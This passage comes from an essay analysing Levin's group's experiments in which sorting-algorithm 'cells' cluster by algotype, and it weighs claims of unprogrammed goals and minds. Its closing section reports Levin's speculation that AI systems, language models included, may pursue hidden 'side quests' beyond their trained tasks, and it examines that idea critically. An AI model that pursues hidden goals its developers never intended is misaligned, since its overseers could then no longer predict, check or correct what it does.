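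Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69, instead of increasing as far as possible. A sorted list of this kind could reach about 0.89, so the process stops well short of the maximum. But any mechanical process repeated 100 times has some average result. By the paper's definition, 0.69 is a goal only if the list returns to it after being disturbed, and the researchers didn't test that.

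### When the cells disagree about the order

In another set of runs, one algotype sorted the numbers in increasing order and the other in decreasing order. All the lists began with sortedness near 50 percent, and none became fully sorted.

| Rising | Falling | Final sortedness (rising order) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

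Bubble thus prevailed over both Selection and Insertion, and Selection prevailed over Insertion. The result was most one-sided between Bubble and Insertion, probably because Bubble cells never have to wait and keep disturbing the order that Insertion cells wait for. Sortedness rose throughout with Bubble and Insertion, but with Bubble and Selection it dropped sharply, recovered to about 48 percent and then fell again.

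The paper's discussion describes the outcome as a dynamic equilibrium in which individual cells can still move, but according to a figure caption, nothing changes after the stable point. Cells sorting in opposite directions can swap endlessly. In waveplate's *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an online demonstration unconnected with Levin's group, rising and falling cells both follow a Bubble-like rule. If a rising 5 stands before a falling 3, the 5 moves right. The falling 3 then has a larger number on its right, so it moves right too, restoring the original order. The proof that sorting must finish relies on every swap removing an inversion, so it fails when some cells put inversions back. None of the mixtures in the paper pairs Bubble with Bubble, so some of its lists may have come to a complete stop.

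### A prediction about flatworms

At the end of the opposed runs, aggregation was still above its starting level of about 0.5. This makes them the closest match in the paper to a long-standing puzzle about planarians, flatworms that can regrow a severed head. One species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, has a rounded head, and another, *P. felina*, has a hammer-shaped one. In *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (2012), Lobo, Beane and Levin imagined using radiation to kill the stem cells in half of a round-headed worm, replacing them with stem cells from the other species, and then cutting off the worm's head. The new head might be round, hammer-shaped or something in between, or the two sets of cells might go on remodelling it forever.

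According to *Collective intelligence* (2024), a review of collective behaviour in biology, no existing model predicts the result. Zhang and colleagues believe that theirs does. They expect a patchwork of tissue islands, each with the identity of one parent species, even if the two kinds of cell don't differ in how they stick to one another. This is a testable hypothesis, but they did not run the experiment. Part of the technique exists, since *Articulating the “stem cell niche” paradigm* (2022) describes experiments in which a single transplanted stem cell could replenish all the tissues of an irradiated *S. mediterranea*.

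Extending the result from lists to worms is a large step. In lists with no repeated numbers, clusters always dissolved when the cells shared a goal, so the prediction depends on treating the two species as having opposing goals. The strongest clustering also involved Selection cells, whose long jumps have no counterpart in a worm. Unlike cells in a list, stem cells divide and leave their daughters next to each other, which would create patches of each species even without any effect like the one in the arrays. To rule out division as the cause, an experimenter would need a worm with two differently marked sets of stem cells from the same species, a control like the one in the paper.

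## Does this show goals or intelligence that nobody programmed?

Levin accepts that the clustering has a mechanical explanation. In November 2025 he told Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Michael Levin*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that anyone could trace the effect through the algorithm and would find no miracle. He claims that a system can follow every step of its program while also doing something else, which can include pursuing a goal of its own.

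### The case for unprogrammed goals

The programmer chose a sorted list as the goal, and every step of the code serves that goal, not clustering. A programmer who wanted cells to gather by algotype would have to add instructions for watching a neighbour, working out which algorithm it follows and moving towards cells of the same kind. The lists cluster without these instructions. Levin calls the clustering an "intrinsic motivation", meaning that the algorithm neither prescribes nor forbids it. He compares the list to a child who sits in a maths class all day, and whose other interests nobody discovers until the pressure eases. He sees allowing repeated numbers as a way to ease the pressure on the list.

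Levin uses psychological words for a practical reason. He places every system on a "spectrum of persuadability", according to the tools that work on it. A wind-up clock needs a wrench, while an animal responds to training. Only experiments can show where a system belongs, and a guess can place it too high or too low. He adds that a complete physical account can leave out what matters. A physicist could track the movement of air between someone explaining a beautiful proof and a listener, and learn nothing about the mathematics.

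Many scientists follow Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also argue that this rule protects against only one kind of mistake. Treating a simple mechanism as an agent wastes effort, but the opposite mistake may mean missing a medical treatment or doing the agent a moral wrong. They therefore recommend estimating agency accurately rather than keeping estimates low. They limit their own claim to problem-solving that an outside observer can measure, and leave consciousness aside.

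One objection to the spectrum is that no discovery could show that something lies off it. A Substack writer, sweetlyrational, in *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, credits the podcaster Brett Hall with noticing that "persuadability" covers both fixing a clock and convincing a colleague of a theorem, and so distinguishes nothing. The same writer accuses Hall of the opposite error, because Hall maintains that only human beings have minds and gives no test for that either. Levin's best answer is that he can be wrong about where a particular thing falls on the spectrum, for example if he says that training will work on some tissue and it doesn't.

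By that standard, how to classify the sorting lists depends on which tools are most useful for understanding them, and so far those tools are arithmetical. Counting inversions gives the number of swaps that Bubble and Insertion cells need, and simple averages predict the errors around immovable Bubble cells to within 2 percent. The idea that cells like their own kind has yet to predict any of the paper's numbers. It did lead to the untested prediction about flatworms, and the researchers presumably measured clustering because they were interested in behaviour. Those are good reasons to run such experiments, but they don't settle how to interpret the results.

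### From "no magic" to a space of minds

The claim has become much stronger since the paper. Zhang and colleagues wrote, "There is no magic here, of course," because everything that happens is in some way a consequence of the rules. They claimed only that predicting such behaviour often requires different concepts, even if people can explain it afterwards. But their wording was already inconsistent. They wrote in one place that the cells "act as though" they had an affinity for each other, and in another that the new behaviours "actively seek to maximize" certain properties. Levin titled his blog post about the paper "What do algorithms want?"

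In the Fridman interview, Levin dropped the "as though" and said that the list wants to cluster and people force it to sort. He also suggested that engineers might get "free compute" from such effects. Sorting takes steps and energy, he argued, but the clustering took no extra steps.

A mixed list makes no additional moves in order to cluster, because every move that brings cells of the same kind together is a swap that the sorting already requires. The clustering is a by-product of sorting, though it might still be useful. To show that it saves work, someone would have to find a task that the clusters solve and then count the work of reading them off at the right moment, since in a list without repeats they are gone by the end.

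Levin brought up free computation while explaining how anyone could know that a "Platonic space" exists. In *Symposium on the Platonic Space*, Levin (2025) described this as a structured, non-physical space of patterns. It contains the properties of mathematical objects and perhaps other patterns, which appear in the living world as anatomy and behaviour. In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) argued that some facts are not physical, since no change to the constants of physics would alter the distribution of the prime numbers. People discover these facts rather than choose them. For example, someone who starts from the basics of set theory will eventually arrive at one particular value of *e*, the base of natural logarithms. Levin added that such facts matter to physical things, and that evolution can exploit them without having to produce them.

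The further, controversial proposal is that the mind relates to the brain as mathematics relates to physics. On this view, minds are also patterns that physical things can host. Levin's *Ingressing Minds* (2026), published in the journal *Philosophies* in September, proposes that some patterns on the same spectrum as mathematical truths "are kinds of minds". Its abstract draws on engineered organisms and doesn't mention sorting, though it does claim that these "free lunches" aren't limited to living things. The March post likewise extends the idea to minimal computational systems in general. The direct link to the sorting experiments comes from the interview. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) quotes Levin as writing that, of his many unpopular positions, this one "has by far generated the most pushback".

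The sorting results can offer little support for the hypothesis. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people discover mathematics or invent it, but both sides should expect the same clustering from the same rules, so the clustering isn't evidence for either view. Levin is unsure how much of his argument would change if people generated the patterns. Even if mathematical facts exist independently and constrain what a list can do, we would need a further reason to think that any of them are minds.

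Levin does propose a test for the space as a whole. He says that over the next twenty years or so, researchers will either learn to map which constructions bring out which patterns or find that the patterns are random, in which case he will have been wrong. A successful map would be valuable, but it would show only that the patterns are orderly, and a physicalist could use the same map.

He prefers this programme to calling the behaviour "emergent", which in his view only means that somebody was surprised. That complaint about the word is fair, but in this case we can work out what the cells' moves imply without relying on either the programme or the word. This explains, for example, why clusters of Bubble and Insertion cells must break up even when numbers repeat.

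### Whether it is still bubble sort

Hall (2026) devoted an episode of his podcast ToKCast to the experiments, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, whose full title includes the words "Bait and Switch". His written summary praises Levin's work on worms that regrow their heads and says the sorting "research", a word he puts in quotation marks, is quite a departure from that work.

In a post on the forum Hacker News, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim wrote that Hall's critique had clarified the issue. Vladiim argued that once each number acts for itself, researchers are studying a system of many agents rather than the original algorithm, and that everyone knows such systems produce unexpected patterns.

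Zhang and colleagues were open about the change, and they present it as a deliberate break with one of two assumptions. It matters less for some results than for others. Insertion cells make the same swaps in the same order as the textbook program, and the temporary setbacks in sortedness also appeared in the traditional programs.

The objection is a good one for clustering. A list made up entirely of Bubble cells can't cluster by algotype, because every cell has the same one. Clustering requires a mixed list, and computer scientists had not spent sixty years studying those. This weakens Levin's argument to Fridman that if bubble sort could still surprise people after so much study, language models surely can. The surprise came from a new system that included bubble sort, not from bubble sort alone. The experiments still support the more modest point that people can fully understand two simple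 rules and fail to foresee what happens when they are combined in one list.

### Complexity and competence

vladiim's second point was that none of this is new. In John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, each square of a grid is live or dead, and the number of live squares around it determines its next state. No rule mentions movement, yet some small shapes travel across the grid. Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) explored many other systems of this type, known as cellular automata.

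Levin replies that the lists show competencies that a behavioural scientist would recognise, and that he isn't talking about complexity or unpredictability. The paper makes a similar distinction, treating cellular automata and fractals as merely complex. Levin has since shifted his distinction, or at least blurred it, by telling Fridman that his group had found "some weird stuff" in a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a system even simpler than the lists.

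The reply works only if the two behaviours are competencies. It's doubtful that the setbacks are, because an ordinary swap often reduces sortedness even when there is no obstacle. The clustering does occur regularly, but it's hard to say what it is a competence *at*, since it doesn't help to sort the list and nobody has identified another problem that it solves.

vladiim overstates the case in the other direction by writing that "of course" agents with different strategies will separate. They separate if their rules take them to different places or make them active at different times. Two different rules that did neither would leave the mixture as it was, so somebody had to look.

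The phrase "neither prescribed nor forbidden" also lets in far too much. A program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9 produces results ending in 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1, which reads the same in both directions. No line of the code asks for this or rules it out. It happens because

(10 − n)² = n² + 10 × (10 − 2n),

so the squares of n and 10 − n differ by a multiple of 10 and share a last digit. Levin could happily accept this as a pattern that the programmer got for free. But hardly anyone would say that the program is motivated to write palindromes. A motivation has to involve more than an unrequested pattern, and the paper's definition of a goal, as a target that a system can reach despite interference, offers a reasonable way to say what more.

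### Where the feedback is

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin distinguish the repair of living tissue from mere "open-loop emergence", but they call their own sorting rules "purely open-loop with no feedback". By that distinction, the lists would seem to belong with cellular automata rather than with living tissue.

That description understates what the lists do. A Bubble cell reads its neighbours, swaps with one of them, and then reads the neighbours in its new position. Each swap changes the cell's later input, which makes a small feedback loop. Together these loops correct errors across the whole list. If an experimenter exchanged two numbers in a finished list of Bubble cells and left the rules running, some neighbours would be out of order again and the cells would re-sort them.

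The list therefore pursues a goal, although no cell has a record of the finished order. Levin told Solms on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that the procedure only follows its steps, which is true of the single cell. The energy function that Friston and colleagues discussed describes the whole list, since no cell counts inversions.

No cell reads an algotype, so individual cells have no comparable loop for clustering. The list as a whole might still have one indirectly, because the arrangement of algotypes affects which cells can move, and those moves change the arrangement. But this would count as control only if it raised clustering when clustering was too low and lowered it when clustering was too high.

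### Whether the clusters come back

For lists with repeated numbers, part of the answer follows from the rules. Mixtures of Bubble and Selection cells finished with an average aggregation value of 0.65. If an experimenter then reassigns the algotypes at random without moving any numbers, aggregation drops to about 0.5. The clusters never return after the cells restart, because the numbers are still sorted and no cell can swap.

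The clusters could return without disrupting the sorting, so the usual explanation for their disappearance, that sorting pulls them apart, doesn't apply here. The clustering value of 0.65 was left over from the earlier sorting, and the list has no way to restore it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the clustering aims for a particular value.

A disturbance halfway through a run would be harder to interpret. If the experimenter randomly reassigned the algotypes when aggregation peaked, aggregation might rise a second time. The mechanical explanation also allows for this, because the Selection cells would still have some long jumps to make. The height of the second rise would be more informative. If clustering is a side effect of sorting, the height should depend on how much sorting remains. If the list has a target level of aggregation, aggregation should rise back to about that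 level after the disturbance, and should fall to it when a run starts with the algotypes packed more tightly than usual. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

Even a clear recovery would make clustering a goal only in the broad sense in which a thermostat has one. We would need other evidence to show that the list is an agent, and still more to show that it has anything like a mind. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 2*, the biologist Daniel McShea brought up Mount St. Helens, the volcano in Washington State that erupted in 1980. He pointed out that the ecology there responds even though there is no agent.

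### The inference to AI

Zhang and colleagues tested no AI model. Their paper mentions AI among the systems whose goals people need to predict, and lists AI alignment among the fields that such research could affect. Levin went further, telling Fridman that he found it hard to imagine that bubble sort could do such things and more complex AI systems could not. He admitted that his group had looked at only about five other systems.

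Part of this is sensible. Designed systems may have tendencies their makers didn't foresee, so testers should look beyond the task a system was built to do. The lists are a good example, because the researchers wrote every rule themselves and were still surprised. But the lists can't show how common such tendencies are in AI systems or how much harm they might do. Such tendencies are also hard to look for. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin acknowledge that they examined only one unprogrammed behaviour, aggregation, and that there may be others nobody knows to test for. A wider search would turn up more patterns, many as trivial as the palindrome in the squares, and each would need a control and a disturbance test before anyone called it a goal.

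Levin's more speculative idea is that language is what people force language models to do, much as they force the lists to sort. If so, what a model writes might be a "red herring", and its real tendencies might lie where nobody has looked. He calls these possible extra activities "side quests" and says no one yet knows whether they have anything to do with language.

The comparison is difficult because it is unclear what counts as prescribed in a language model. A sorting cell follows a rule of a line or two, so anyone can check what it prescribes. Developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of internal values, rather than writing out the model's behaviour. If only that procedure counts as prescribed, then almost everything a model does is an intrinsic motivation, including answering a user's question. If the trained values count too, then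 they and the input determine almost everything the model does apart from chance, so little could qualify as a side quest.

The argument that AI systems must have more of whatever mind the lists have works only if the lists have some, which is the point in dispute. Levin did offer one hopeful observation about unprogrammed goals. When his group placed anthrobots, small moving clusters of human cells, on a scratched layer of neurons, the anthrobots healed the wound, and this was the first thing the researchers had checked for. He called it an "N of one" and said the next twenty findings might be damaging. Anthrobots are also a poor guide to unprogrammed goals in AI, because they consist of human cells, whose ancestors had been repairing wounds for a very long time.
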